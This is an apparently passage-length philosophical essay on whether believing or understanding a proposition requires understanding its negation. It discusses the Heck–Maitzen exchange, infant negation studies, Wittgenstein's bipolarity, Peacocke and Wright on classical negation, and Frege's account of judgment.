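# Whether understanding a proposition requires understanding its negation, and what follows for attributing belief

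## Three claims about belief, understanding and negation

To believe something is to take it to be true. Someone who believes that a cup is full will usually carry it level, leave the jug alone, and be surprised if nothing comes out when she tips it. Philosophers of mind and language disagree about what else she must be able to think, including whether she must understand the negation of her belief, that the cup is not full.

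The question hardly matters for adults, who understand both thoughts, but it matters a good deal for a dog, or for a one-year-old who does not yet use "not" to deny anything. If believing something requires understanding its negation, then a creature that cannot understand negation has no beliefs, however sensibly it behaves. If belief does not require this, it is harder to say how believing that the cup is full differs from merely reacting to full cups. The question also arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they may generate an answer that affirms a sentence and then, when a user rephrases the question, one that affirms its negation.

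### Propositions, negations and contraries

The sentence "The cup is full" is a string of English words. It expresses a proposition, which is what a person believes, doubts or asks about. Different sentences can express the same proposition, as "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). One sentence can also express different propositions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions*, Smith looks out of the window in London and comes to believe that it is raining, while Ramirez in Madrid comes to believe that it is raining because of yesterday's forecast. Smith is right and Ramirez is wrong, so they must believe different propositions, although both would use the same words. A person's "yes" to a sentence is therefore only evidence about which proposition she believes, since she may have misheard it or may mean something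 else by the words.

Write p for the proposition that the cup is full. Its negation, not-p, is the proposition that the cup is not full, and it is true exactly when p is false. Two laws fix this relation. By the law of non-contradiction, p and not-p are never both true; by the law of excluded middle, at least one of them is. (Logicians argue about what to say if there is no cup. Assume that there is one.)

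The proposition that the cup is empty is a contrary of p, because the two cannot both be true but a half-full cup makes both false. Only the first of the two laws applies to contraries. The standard illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) takes from Aristotle's account of opposition, is that a dog cannot be both black and white but may be neither. A proposition also has many contraries but only one negation, at least if differences of wording are ignored, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) credits to the logician Peter Geach. That the cup is empty, that it is a quarter full and that it is lying in pieces on the floor are all contraries of p. Speakers often use a negation to express a contrary, as when they say "I don't like these carrots" to mean that they dislike them. This is harmless in conversation, but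 it causes trouble when somebody is trying to work out whether a child has the concept of negation, because a child who thinks "empty" has not yet thought "not full".

To understand, or grasp, a proposition is to be able to entertain it, whether or not one believes it. People often understand what they do not believe. Stephen Maitzen (2016), a philosopher who wrote for the question-and-answer website AskPhilosophers, gives the example of the Continuum Hypothesis, which Georg Cantor believed and Kurt Gödel believed to be false. There is no reason, he argues, to suppose that either man misunderstood it. Maitzen does allow exceptions. He thinks that anyone who fails to believe that all bachelors are unmarried has failed to grasp what the sentence means.

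### Not believing p, and believing not-p

English makes it easy to confuse believing that something is false with not believing that it is true. "John believes that the school is not closed on Tuesday" ascribes a belief to John. "John does not believe that the school is closed on Tuesday" only denies that he holds a particular belief, so it is true even if he has no opinion about Tuesday. Adler (2000), in *Belief and Negation*, traces part of the confusion to a misuse of the excluded middle. Either p or not-p is true, but it does not follow that everyone believes one or the other, only that everyone either believes p or does not.

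Adler used a question about a table to persuade students that a person may believe neither p nor not-p. The students do not believe that the table contains an odd number of atoms, and they do not believe that it contains an even number. One of the two propositions must be true, but the students can reasonably believe neither because they have no evidence either way. In this respect, believing p and believing not-p behave like contraries.

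Adler says a person cannot believe both a proposition and its negation, but he considers only beliefs held in full awareness and sets aside self-deception and unconscious belief. This restriction suits a lesson in logic. It would beg the question in any discussion of people who seem to hold inconsistent beliefs, so nothing below relies on it.

There are two ways of lacking a belief that matter here, though Adler does not need to distinguish them. The students understand both propositions about the atoms, but they have considered the matter and left it open. An infant has no belief about the atoms because she cannot entertain either proposition. The two cases can look alike from the outside, since neither the students nor the infant will act on a belief that the number is odd.

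### The exchange between Heck and Maitzen

In May 2012 a visitor to AskPhilosophers asked whether understanding a proposition is necessary, but not sufficient, for believing it. Two philosophers replied on 10 May. The first was Richard Heck, who now publishes as Richard Kimberly Heck, and the second was Maitzen. In the version of Heck and Maitzen (2012) that now stands on the site, Heck argues from three premises:

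1. Whoever understands a proposition also understands its negation.
2. Nobody can believe a proposition without understanding it.
3. "It's perfectly possible to believe a proposition and not believe its negation."

Heck concludes that understanding is not sufficient for belief, and the argument is valid. Premise 3 allows for someone who believes that the cup is full and does not believe that it is not full. Premise 2 implies that she understands the proposition that the cup is full, and premise 1 implies that she also understands its negation. She therefore understands a proposition that she does not believe, and one such case is enough to establish the conclusion.

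Maitzen was replying to a different third premise, which he quoted as "It's perfectly possible to believe a proposition and not understand its negation." The change of one verb makes the premises inconsistent. Maitzen rewrote them as claims about entailment: understanding P entails understanding not-P; believing P entails understanding P; believing P does not entail understanding not-P. The first two together imply that believing P entails understanding not-P, which contradicts the third. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so these premises would entail both Heck's conclusion and its opposite. Alexander George added a note to the page, dated 6 June 2014, explaining that Maitzen had taken the premise from Heck's original posting and that Heck had since amended it.

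The original wording was very probably a slip. Heck defended the third premise by saying that even if we sometimes believe contradictions, one would hope we did not always have to. That is a reason to think that a person can believe p without *believing* not-p, but it has no bearing on whether they can do so without *understanding* not-p. Maitzen noticed the mismatch. He could not see why anyone would have to hold contradictory beliefs if the premise he had quoted were false.

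The discarded premise is stronger than its replacement. Given premise 2, anyone who cannot understand not-p cannot believe it either, so any case that makes the discarded premise true also makes its replacement true. The reverse does not hold. In the example of the students and their table, a student who became convinced that the number of atoms was odd would not believe that it was not odd, but she would understand the suggestion. The discarded premise also has some plausibility. A toddler who reaches for a full cup with both hands seems to believe that it is full, and it is not obvious that she can think about its not being full.

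### Why the three claims conflict

Separated from Heck's argument, the original premises become three claims about thinkers in general:

- The negation requirement: whoever understands p understands not-p.
- The understanding requirement: whoever believes p understands p.
- The independence claim: someone can believe p without understanding not-p.

The three claims cannot all be true. Suppose that someone believes p. The understanding requirement implies that she understands p, and the negation requirement then implies that she understands not-p. So nobody can believe p without understanding not-p, which contradicts the independence claim.

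The proof works only if the two requirements hold of every possible thinker. If the negation requirement were just a generalisation about people who actually exist, such as "every oboe player reads music", it would be consistent with the independence claim, which concerns what *can* happen. Philosophers who defend the negation requirement normally intend the stronger version, as a claim about the nature of understanding.

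"Understands" must also have the same meaning throughout. If understanding not-p takes very little in the negation requirement but a great deal in the independence claim, the claims only appear to contradict each other.

Any two of the claims are consistent. To see this it is enough to describe, for each pair, a situation in which both hold.

If there could be a child who understands and believes that the cup is full but has no negative thoughts at all, the understanding requirement and the independence claim are both true. The negation requirement is then false, because she understands the proposition that the cup is full without understanding its negation.

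If the negation requirement and the independence claim both hold in a situation, someone in it must believe a proposition without understanding it. Suppose a small child learns from her parents to say "Daddy is a doctor" and takes it to be true, with almost no idea of what a doctor is. If this counts as believing that Daddy is a doctor, she believes a proposition she does not understand, and the understanding requirement fails. The negation requirement does not apply to her, because it concerns only those who understand p, and she can easily lack an understanding of not-p as well. Heck expected most people to find the understanding requirement obvious, on the ground that to understand a proposition is to be able to take attitudes towards it, and belief is one such attitude. If "understanding" means only that, the requirement is close to true by definition. If it means more than the ability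 to have some attitude or other, the requirement is a substantive claim, and the child is a real difficulty for it.

The two requirements are consistent with each other if only thinkers who can also think the corresponding negative thoughts can have beliefs. Accepting this means rejecting the independence claim and denying that a creature without negation has any of the beliefs it appears to have.

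So logic does not settle which claim to give up. The choice depends heavily on what it takes to understand not-p, and writers on the negation requirement have meant at least four different things by "understanding not-p".

### Four readings of the negation requirement

A single case will help to distinguish the three claims. A child of about nineteen months believes that the cup in front of her is full. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman (2024), in *The development of negation in language and thought*, review a task in which an experimenter hides a toy in one of two buckets, tips one bucket up to show that it is empty, and lets the infant search. Fifteen-month-olds chose at random. Seventeen-month-olds did better than chance, though not significantly better than the younger group, and nineteen-month-olds succeeded reliably. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman conclude that nineteen-month-olds can reason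 with particular contraries, such as full and empty. Children do not reliably follow a clue such as "It's not in the bucket" until some time between 24 and 27 months. The same review makes clear that this delay could be a problem of vocabulary rather than of thought, so it does not prove that a younger child lacks the concept of negation. To test the claims, though, suppose that this child has "full" and "empty" and treats them as excluding each other, but has no general "not".

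On the *discrimination reading*, a thinker understands not-p if she can tell the cases in which p is true from those in which it is false. Our child may well meet this condition. She must do more than treat full and empty cups differently, because a half-full cup is also a case in which p is false. (The bucket task did not test for this, because a bucket either held the toy or did not.) But if she holds out both half-full and empty cups for more, and is content only with a full one, she is telling the cases apart correctly. She can do this without ever having had a negative thought, because picking out the full cups is enough to separate them from all the others.

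This reading fits Robert Stalnaker's theory of belief, in which the content of a belief is the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, where the belief is true. Grasping p then means dividing the possibilities into those where p is true and those where it is false, and the same division serves for not-p. It also follows that understanding can come in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Stalnaker's example of a child who has learned the words "Daddy is a doctor". At some stage she half-believes it, because she can rule out some but not all of the possibilities incompatible with his being a doctor. Similarly, a child who reacts firmly to empty cups but haphazardly to cups that are three-quarters full would half-understand the proposition that the cup is full.

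"Telling the cases apart" must, however, mean knowing what the difference between them would consist in, not having a practical test for it. Adler's students understand the question of whether the number of atoms is odd, though they have no way of finding out. Knowing the difference in this sense is less than being able to detect it and presumably more than a nineteen-month-old needs for cups. Understood this way, the discrimination reading makes the negation requirement very plausible, and the three claims still conflict. The independence claim is the natural one to abandon, because it would now mean that someone could believe that the cup is full with no sense of how a full cup differs from any other. Such a person seems not to have the belief at all. We can give up the claim and still attribute beliefs to infants and animals, since they can discriminate too.

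The *operator reading* is more demanding. The thinker must be able to think the negated thought itself, that the cup is not full, and to reason with it. In logic, an operator turns one proposition into another, and negation turns each proposition into the one with the opposite truth value. Suppose somebody could convey to our child, without words, only that the cup on the high shelf is not full. Someone with the operator would conclude that the cup may be empty or partly full. Our child can only treat the cup as empty, because "empty" is the only alternative to "full" that she has. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman suggest how a child might acquire the operator. She would begin with particular pairs of contraries, come to see them as instances of a single relation, and finally generalise to everything contrary to p, taken together.

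She fails the test, although she believes that the cup is full and seems to understand it. On this reading the conflict is serious, and the negation requirement looks like the weakest of the three claims. A defender has to maintain that she does not really understand that the cup is full, and has to support that verdict with something other than her lack of "not". The operator reading also requires an endless series of further understanding. Negation applies to its own results, so if understanding p brings an understanding of not-p, it also brings an understanding of not-not-p, and so on. (For Stalnaker p and not-not-p are the same proposition, so on his view the series stops after one step.) That is tolerable in an account of adults, who can build indefinitely many thoughts out of parts they already have, but it is a lot to require of anyone who understands that a cup is full.

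On the *reflective reading*, the thinker must have the idea that a thought may be false. She must be able to think not only that the cup is not full, but also that she or someone else might be wrong in taking it to be full. The philosopher Donald Davidson held a similar view about belief itself. He thought that nobody has beliefs without the concept of belief, and that having this concept includes recognising that beliefs can be false. Our child would fail this test, and so would many older children. If at two and a half she correctly says "cup not full", she passes the operator test, but many developmental psychologists hold that children do not recognise that beliefs can be false until they are at least three. If they are right, the reflective reading and the understanding requirement together imply that two-year-olds have no beliefs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls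 "seemingly implausible". The age is disputed, and some researchers find earlier signs of the ability. Davidson's defenders can appeal to this evidence, but his view remains hard to accept.

José Luis Bermúdez's view in *Thinking without Words* would close the gap between the operator reading and the reflective reading. He holds that thinking a thought that contains "not" requires the ability to think about how the truth value of one thought bears on the truth value of another. If so, our two-and-a-half-year-old either has some idea of truth and falsity or has not really had the negated thought. Butterfill (2004), in *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez*, objects that Bermúdez states this premise without arguing for it. Someone who thinks that the cat is not here is thinking about a cat, and she does not seem to be thinking about truth values in anything like the same sense.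 Bermúdez should explain how she uses an ability to think about truth values or, if she doesn't use it, why she needs to have it. Butterfill has not shown that the premise is false, but until someone answers him there is no good reason to treat the two readings as one.

Unlike the other three, the *conditional reading* covers only thinkers who already have a concept of negation. On this reading, if such a thinker understands p, she also understands not-p. This is hard to deny. Anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. Philosophers call this feature of thought systematicity, and the obvious explanation for it is that thinkers can recombine the parts of their thoughts. Someone who can think that the cup is full, and who has the concept of negation, has all the parts of the thought that the cup is not full. Our child lacks that concept,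 so the requirement does not apply to her and she cannot be a counterexample to it.

Heck's reason for the first premise supports this reading but no stronger one. Heck wrote that the premise "just seems to follow from your understanding what negation is", and it does follow for someone who understands what negation is. But the child in our example does not, so Heck's reason shows nothing about what else she understands.

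If understanding a proposition requires understanding its negation only for those who have a concept of negation, the three claims no longer conflict. The proof starts as before. The child believes that the cup is full, so by the understanding requirement she understands that proposition. The second step fails because it applies only if she has a concept of negation, which she lacks. She therefore believes and understands p without understanding not-p, and all three claims are true of her.

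Heck's own argument still works after the change. To show that understanding is not sufficient for belief, Heck needs only one person who understands something she does not believe. Any adult who believes that the cup is full is an example. She has the concept of negation, so even the conditional requirement implies that she understands that the cup is not full, which she does not believe.

Restoring the original conflict requires the further premise that nobody can understand any proposition without having a concept of negation. This premise is much stronger than anything Heck says in the exchange, and it needs its own argument. One place to look for that argument is Gottlob Frege's late essay "Negation", which Heck recommends for the details.

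## Knowing what would make a proposition false

There is a shorter argument than Frege's for thinking that nobody understands a proposition without understanding its negation. It starts from what a person has to know in order to understand anything. Someone who understands that the cup is full must have some idea of how things stand if that is true. She also seems to need some idea of how things stand if it is false, since otherwise she would not know what "full" excludes. But the cases in which it is false that the cup is full are exactly the cases in which the cup is not full. So she already knows when the negation is true, and it is hard to see what else she could need. In steps:

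1. To understand p is to know what is the case if p is true and what is the case if p is false.
2. What is the case if p is false is what is the case if not-p is true, and the other way round.
3. So whoever understands p knows what is the case if not-p is true, and what is the case if not-p is false.
4. So whoever understands p understands not-p.

The argument uses premise 1 twice. Step 3 requires only that this knowledge be *necessary* for understanding p, while step 4 requires that the same sort of knowledge be *sufficient* for understanding not-p. The necessity claim is much easier to believe, and most objections to the argument are objections to the sufficiency claim.

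### The two poles of a proposition

Premise 1 comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Notes on Logic*, which he dictated in 1913. He held that understanding a proposition means knowing how things are if it is true and how they are if it is false, but doesn't require knowing whether it is true. He called these two cases the poles of the proposition, and commentators call the doctrine bipolarity. He compared the form of a proposition to a straight line, which divides the points of a plane into those on its right and those on its left.

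Hanks (2014), in *Bipolarity and Sense in the Tractatus*, explains how the comparison works for predicates that express relations. The predicate "is taller than", for example, divides all ordered pairs of people into two groups, those whose first member is taller than the second and those whose first member is not. To understand "Ann is taller than Bob" is to know how the predicate divides the pairs and in which group the sentence places Ann and Bob, in that order. "Ann is not taller than Bob" uses the same division but places the same pair in the other group. This is roughly what Wittgenstein had in mind when he wrote that p and not-p have opposite sense. He added that they have the same "meaning", by which he meant the fact that actually corresponds to a proposition. If Ann is not taller than Bob, that one fact makes the first sentence false and the second true.

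Wittgenstein wrote that to understand p, we must also know that ~p (his sign for not-p) implies "p is false". Taken literally, this means that nobody understands p until she can think ~p, so using the remark as a premise seems to assume the conclusion that understanding a proposition requires understanding its negation. But he also gave a less demanding description, on which someone understands "x R y" when she knows that it distinguishes the cases in which the relation holds from those in which it does not. A philosopher needs the word "not" to describe this knowledge, but it does not follow that the person who has the knowledge needs it too, just as a cyclist does not need the equations that describe how she keeps her balance.

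In *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, finished in 1918, Wittgenstein gave a shorter formula, which no longer mentioned the false case: to understand a proposition is to know what is the case if it is true. If the argument starts from this formula, it needs an extra step, from knowing the true case to knowing the false one. Other remarks in the book suggest how he would have supplied that step. He held that a proposition must leave reality only two alternatives, "yes or no". It also picks out a place in logical space, his term for the whole range of possibilities, and its negation picks out what lies outside that place.

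The extra step is reasonable if the thinker knows where the boundary lies, because she then knows what falls on each side of it, but less reasonable if she knows only a few clear examples. A child who has only ever seen cups filled to the brim, and has learned to call them full, knows something about what is the case if a cup is full. But she may not know how much has to be missing before it stops being full. By the 1913 standard, she does not yet understand the proposition. The formula in the *Tractatus* leaves it unclear whether she does, so the earlier version is the better premise.

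Hanks thinks that most commentators misunderstand bipolarity when they take it to mean that every proposition can be true and can be false. In his view, this follows from the deeper fact that every proposition represents two possible states of affairs, one positive and one negative. But an elementary proposition, the simplest kind, asserts only the positive one. For example, "Ann is taller than Bob" represents both Ann's being taller and her not being taller, but asserts only that she is taller. Hanks illustrates this with Wittgenstein's comparison of propositions to arrows. An arrow determines two directions, from tail to head and from head to tail, but points in only one.

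Something must therefore settle which way a proposition points. On Hanks's reading of the *Notes on Logic*, conventions about the predicate draw the line and assign truth to one side of it. In principle a convention could draw the line without assigning truth to either side, which would leave a proposition with two poles and no sense. Hanks finds no convention for assigning truth in the *Tractatus*, where Wittgenstein treats propositions as pictures, and he considers two replacements. The first is that correlating the names with people and the predicate with a relation is enough to make the whole sentence a picture of Ann's being taller, much as putting an arrowhead on one end of a line makes it point. The second is that speakers first take the whole sentence to say that things are so, and the correlations follow from that. They could equally have taken it to say that things are *not* so,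 just as one can use a drawing of two men fencing to show what they were not doing. Hanks leans towards the second account, though he calls this speculative.

If Hanks is right about representation, the negation requirement looks very strong. Anyone who understands that Ann is taller than Bob already has in view both her being taller and her not being taller. To understand the negation, they only have to reverse the proposition's direction, meaning which of the two is said to obtain. But Vidal (2026), in *Negación y realidad en el Tractatus de Wittgenstein*, argues that a proposition cannot represent both, because it would then be true whether or not Ann were taller. Hanks would presumably answer that representing a state of affairs is different from saying that it obtains. Vidal replies that the *Tractatus* has no room for such neutral representation, because in the *Tractatus* representing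 a situation already has a direction.

Vidal may well be right about the *Tractatus*, but the dispute makes little difference to the argument from content. He agrees that understanding what it would be for p to be false requires understanding what it would be for not-p to be true. He denies only that a person must represent a second situation to do so.

### Four kinds of weather

Stalnaker's account of propositions as sets of possible worlds makes Wittgenstein's line more exact. The negation of a proposition is the complement of its set, which contains all the other possible worlds.

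| Possibility | It is raining | It is not raining | It is raining and windy | It is not both raining and windy | It is dry and calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, wind | true | false | true | false | false |
| Rain, no wind | true | false | false | true | false |
| Dry, wind | false | true | false | true | false |
| Dry, no wind | false | true | false | true | true |

The truth-table column for a negation reverses every entry in the column for the original proposition. Four possibilities yield sixteen sets, and so sixteen propositions, but only eight divisions, because a proposition and its negation divide the possibilities in the same way. If grasping a proposition is just making the division, nobody can grasp a proposition without grasping its negation.

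"It is dry and calm" is a contrary of "It is raining and windy" but not its negation, since both are false on a dry, windy day. "It is raining and windy" has six contraries of this kind, each true in one or two of the three remaining cases (rainy and calm, dry and windy, dry and calm). Only its negation is true in all three.

This depends on which possibilities are in the table. If the weather could only be wet and windy or dry and calm, "It is dry and calm" would be true exactly when "It is raining and windy" was false, with no middle case. Most pairs of words leave a middle case, but some do not, even without an artificial restriction. *The Singular Square*, a paper on contrariety and double negation, gives the example of an integer, which must be either even or odd. So a pupil who has "even" and "odd" can cover all the integers that are not even without using "not".

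Mathematics poses a serious problem for the possible-worlds version, as an example of Vidal's shows. "6 − 3 = 2" is false in every possible situation and "6 ÷ 3 = 2" is true in every one, so if propositions are sets of possibilities, the second *is* the negation of the first. But a child who can subtract and has never heard of division understands the first and not the second. Vidal uses the example to show that understanding one proposition does not guarantee understanding another, even when the falsity of the first is necessarily equivalent to the truth of the second.

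The obvious repair is to restrict the argument to matters that could have gone either way, such as the weather or the contents of a cup. Wittgenstein would not have objected, since in 1913 he held that "p or not-p" has no meaning because it does not divide the plane. The restricted argument does not establish the negation requirement as stated, which covers every proposition, but it still applies to nearly everything that anyone has wanted to say about the beliefs of infants and animals.

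### Sorting cases without thinking "not"

A cistern's float valve lets water in until the cistern is full, then shuts it off. It separates full from not full quite reliably without understanding either. So sorting cases cannot be enough for understanding a negation.

As stated, the objection is unfair to the argument, since premise 1 concerns what a thinker *knows*, and the valve knows nothing. But a version of it survives if we replace the valve with the child who holds out half-full and empty cups for more, since she does know what a full cup is. On Stalnaker's view, believing that the cup is not full means locating the actual world among those where it is not full, and she seems to do this whenever she asks for more. But she would also do this if she thought only that the cup was half full, or only that it was empty. Her sorting does not require a thought that covers both cases and leaves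 open which is actual. A thinker with a general "not" has that thought, can use it after an "if", and can apply the same "not" to other subjects, such as the weather.

For Vidal, understanding what it is for p to be false is the same as understanding what it is for not-p to be true, because the same fact makes p false and not-p true. Otherwise, he argues, we could establish that "Ann is taller than Bob" was false by failing to find her greater height among the positive facts, but would then have to search the negative facts separately to establish that "Ann is not taller than Bob" was true. That would be absurd, but it shows at most that there is only one fact, and people can know about one thing in two ways. For example, a tourist may know that the tall man is late without knowing that the mayor is late, even if the tall man is the mayor.

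Another reply draws on Wittgenstein, who held that nothing in reality corresponds to the word "not". If the word adds nothing to the content, perhaps someone who understands a proposition has nothing further to understand in its negation. The weather table gives this some support, since the column for a negation contains no information that was missing from the original column. But someone still has to swap the entries, and that may take a further ability. People who have walked from the station to the museum often get lost on the way back, even though the return route is the same streets in reverse order. Wittgenstein may be right that "not" stands for nothing, but it does not follow that anyone who understands p can negate it.

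The objection therefore succeeds against the operator reading, on which understanding not-p means thinking the negated thought and reasoning with it. It does not affect the discrimination reading, which requires only telling cases where p is true from cases where p is false.

### Not-not-p, and so on

The negation requirement also applies to not-p, so understanding p requires understanding not-p, not-not-p and so on without end. Wittgenstein worried about something similar in the logic of Frege and Bertrand Russell, where infinitely many propositions (not-not-p, not-not-not-not-p and so on) follow from a single fact. He found this "hardly credible" and blamed the notation. In his own notation, he wrote a proposition's two poles, a and b, on either side of it. Negating the proposition adds a new outer pair of poles in reverse order, and negating it again adds another pair, which restores the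 original order. Only the link between the outermost and innermost poles matters, so not-not-p is the same symbol as p. Similarly, taking the complement of a set twice gives the original set.

That stops the regress for anyone who thinks that propositions true in the same cases are the same proposition. Many philosophers reject this, and the example of subtraction and division shows why. On a more fine-grained view, propositions have parts, much as sentences do, and "not" occurs twice in not-not-p and nowhere in p. On this view, the two are different propositions, and so are all the later ones in the series.

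A defender of the negation requirement can answer that one general ability covers the whole series of negations. Someone who can add one to any number understands endlessly many numbers without having thought of each, and someone who can negate any proposition likewise understands endlessly many negations. She may lose track at the fifth "not", but only because her attention fails. This seems to be a good answer as far as infinity is concerned, because understanding is an ability to entertain propositions, and a finite creature can have an ability with no upper limit.

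But to have a concept of negation, at least on the operator reading, is to have the general ability to negate any proposition. The defender has explained why a thinker with this ability understands the whole series, but has given no reason to think that everyone who understands p has it. The difficulty arises at the first step, from p to not-p. On a coarse-grained view, this step requires nothing more than understanding p, because understanding either proposition consists in dividing the cases where p is true from those where it is false. On a fine-grained view, the step takes a further ability, so knowing when p is true and when it is false is not enough for understanding not-p. The requirement then holds only for thinkers who already have the concept of negation, which is the conditional reading.

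### The weakest proposition incompatible with p

Knowing what p excludes may just be knowing some of its contraries, and no list of contraries is the same as p's negation.

Philosophers have often tried to explain negation in terms of situations that exclude each other. *An Argument for Minimal Logic* (Kürbis 2019) describes an account that Demos published in 1917, on which "John is not at home" conveys that *some* contrary of his being at home is true, such as his being at the shop. Huw Price, whom Kürbis also discusses, takes the ability to recognise incompatibility to be more primitive than the use of negation. If either is right, a creature could appreciate that two situations exclude each other before it could think "not". To think "not", it would also have to generalise over all the alternatives that a situation excludes. Kürbis quotes Hobbes's remark that the things unlike white are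 infinite in number, and that we could not have gathered them under a single name except by a negative one such as "not white".

Christopher Peacocke gave a precise account of the missing generality in a 1987 British Academy lecture. He proposed that the negation of A is the *weakest* proposition incompatible with A, meaning the one that follows from every other proposition incompatible with A. In the table, "It is dry and calm" is incompatible with "It is raining and windy", but it is too strong to be its negation because it also excludes rain without wind. "It is not both raining and windy" excludes only the combination. Peacocke held that any ordinary thinker who grasps the concept of negation can recognise that this is what negation is. He also held that the classical rules for negation follow, including the inference from not-not-A to A.

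Crispin Wright (1993), in *On an Argument on Behalf of Classical Negation*, accepts the first claim with a small change. There may be several equally weak propositions incompatible with A, so he prefers to say that not-A is true when, and only when, something incompatible with A is true. He argues that A and "A is true" entail each other, so not-A and "A is not true" do too. If anything incompatible with A is true, then A is not true, and so not-A is true.

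Wright rejects the second claim. Peacocke had asked us to suppose that not-not-A is true and A is not. Since not-not-A is incompatible with not-A, not-A is not true either. But not-A, as the weakest proposition incompatible with A, must be true whenever A is not, so the supposition leads to a contradiction. Wright replies that the contradiction shows only that, if not-not-A is true, it is not the case that A is not true. Getting from there to A requires cancelling a double negation, which is the step in dispute.

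The gap matters to intuitionists, who reject the inference from not-not-A to A. For an intuitionist about mathematics, to claim that A is to claim that A is provable. One might prove that A cannot be refuted and still have no proof of A, so not-not-A is weaker than A. In Wright's view, intuitionists and classical logicians can agree that a proposition's negation is the weakest proposition incompatible with it, but they disagree about which propositions there are. Kürbis thinks the incompatibility account supports even less logic than intuitionists accept, since it does not yield the rule that everything follows from a contradiction.

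This affects the argument from content only at premise 2, which treats p and not-p as two sides of one line, so that the falsity of not-p is simply the truth of p. Intuitionists deny that the falsity of not-p is the truth of p, but they can accept the rest of the premise. In place of the part they deny, they can use the formula from the *Tractatus* that to understand not-p is to know when it is true, and it is true when something incompatible with p is true. Their regress also stops at not-not-p, up to logical equivalence, because, as Wright notes, three negations collapse into one in intuitionist logic.

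Neither Peacocke's proposal nor Wright's revision shows that a thinker who can recognise contraries of p must understand not-p. Both are accounts of what negation is, and Peacocke's claim about what ordinary thinkers can recognise applies only to those who already grasp negation. The child with the cups may respond to each cup in a way that matches the weakest condition incompatible with fullness, without ever having a single thought that applies to every cup that meets it.

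The argument from content thus supports the discrimination reading, at least for contingent propositions. It also fits the conditional reading, since a thinker who knows what would make p true and what would make it false needs only a general grasp of "not" to understand not-p. It doesn't support the operator reading, and it is even further from supporting the reflective reading, since a thinker can know what would make p false without having any idea that she might be mistaken about it. A defender of the operator reading will have to look at the act of judging, to which Irad Kimhi has applied Wittgenstein's two poles more ambitiously.

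## Judging as a choice between a proposition and its negation

If somebody asks a woman whether the cup is full and she answers "yes", she has also turned down the answer "no", and she did not need a second decision to do so. Some philosophers conclude that every judgment concerns two propositions, one that the thinker accepts and one that she rejects. This suggests another argument:

1. To judge that p is, in the same act, to reject not-p.
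2. Nobody can reject a proposition without grasping it.
3. So whoever can judge that p grasps not-p.

The conclusion directly contradicts the independence claim, at least for beliefs we reach by judging. To get the negation requirement as well, we have to assume that anyone who understands p can judge that p. That assumption is fairly safe if p is about cups or the weather.

The argument depends on the word "reject", which can mean two things. In one sense, a voter rejects Bob just by voting for Ann in a two-candidate election, even if the voter has never heard of him. If judging that p is a rejection of not-p only in this sense, premise 1 is true but premise 2 is false, because people can reject things they know nothing about. In the other sense, rejecting not-p means considering it and turning it down. Premise 2 is then true, but premise 1 needs a defence.

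### Frege on opposite thoughts

Frege came close to stating premise 1 in notes he never published. Johnston (2024), in *Wittgenstein and Frege on Negation and Denial*, quotes a remark from 1906: "To make a judgment is to make a choice between opposite thoughts." For Frege, a thought is a proposition, not an event in somebody's mind. He wrote that every thought has an opposite, and that accepting a thought and rejecting its opposite are a single act.

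Frege gave his logical notation a sign for asserting but none for denying, because anyone who wants to deny that the cup is full can assert that it is not full. This argument requires only that every thought have an opposite, whether or not the person thinking it has considered that opposite.

*Frege on Negative Judgement and Assertion* defends a stronger reading, on which every judgment both recognises one thought as true and rejects the opposite thought as false. This fits a physicist who wavers over whether neutrinos have mass and then decides, but it fits other judgments less well. Mark Textor gives the example of judging that 1 = 1, where a rational person has no alternative to weigh. Someone who has known for years that snow is white can also say so again without considering whether it might not be. A child who glances at a cup and sees that it is full also seems to weigh no alternative,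 since she was not trying to settle a question. So even the stronger reading supports premise 1 only for thinkers who are choosing between answers.

"Negation" (Frege 1919), the essay Heck recommends, gives the argument even less support. Frege begins by distinguishing grasping a thought from judging it to be true. We can understand the question whether three is greater than five before we answer it. The right answer is "no", so the thought we grasped was false. We also grasp thoughts without judging them when they are parts of larger thoughts. Frege's example is the thought that if a man accused of murder was in Rome at the time of the murder, he is innocent. A juror can judge this to be true without having an opinion about where the accused was or whether he is guilty. She grasps three thoughts, the whole and its two parts, but judges only the whole to be true.

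Frege then argues that there is only one way of judging. Someone who answers "no" when asked whether the cup is full does not perform a special negative act. She judges it to be true that the cup is not full. Frege's case for this depends on inferences such as the following:

- If the cup is not full, someone has drunk from it.
- The cup is not full.
- So someone has drunk from it.

The inference works only if the second line expresses the same thought as the "if" clause of the first. But a person who asserts the first line is not denying that the cup is full, since she may not know whether it is. So "not" must be part of the thought rather than an act of denial. Logic therefore already needs assertion and "not", and Frege sees no reason to add denial. On this account, a person who judges that the cup is full acknowledges that one thought is true and need not reject another.

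Frege holds that a thought is complete in itself, whereas negation needs a thought to complete it. He compares negation to a coat, which cannot stand upright unless it is wrapped round somebody. Not-p therefore depends on p. Nobody could think that the cup is not full without grasping the thought that it is full, because "I cannot negate what is not there", as Frege writes. But he gives no reason to believe that grasping p requires grasping not-p. His essay therefore does not support Heck's first premise, and it certainly does not show that understanding a proposition always requires a concept of negation.

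A defender might reply that Frege saw no logical difference between affirmative and negative thoughts. Since p and not-p contradict each other, we could equally well treat p as the negation of not-p, and then p would depend on not-p. But in the essay Frege says only that negating a thought twice leaves its truth value unchanged, which does not make p and not-not-p the same thought. Even if they are the same, it does not follow that everyone who grasps p has arrived at it by negating twice, just as a child who can count twelve eggs need not know that twelve is half of twenty-four.

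### Winning and losing at chess

Johnston thinks Frege was not even entitled to the remarks in his notes. He first asks what would make judging and denying genuine opposites. When Jack plays Jill at chess, Jack's winning and Jill's losing are the same event. If denying p is the opposite of judging p in this way, then for the judgment to be correct just is for the denial to be incorrect. Johnston calls this strong opposition. Weak opposition requires only that one act cannot be correct unless the other is incorrect, for whatever reason.

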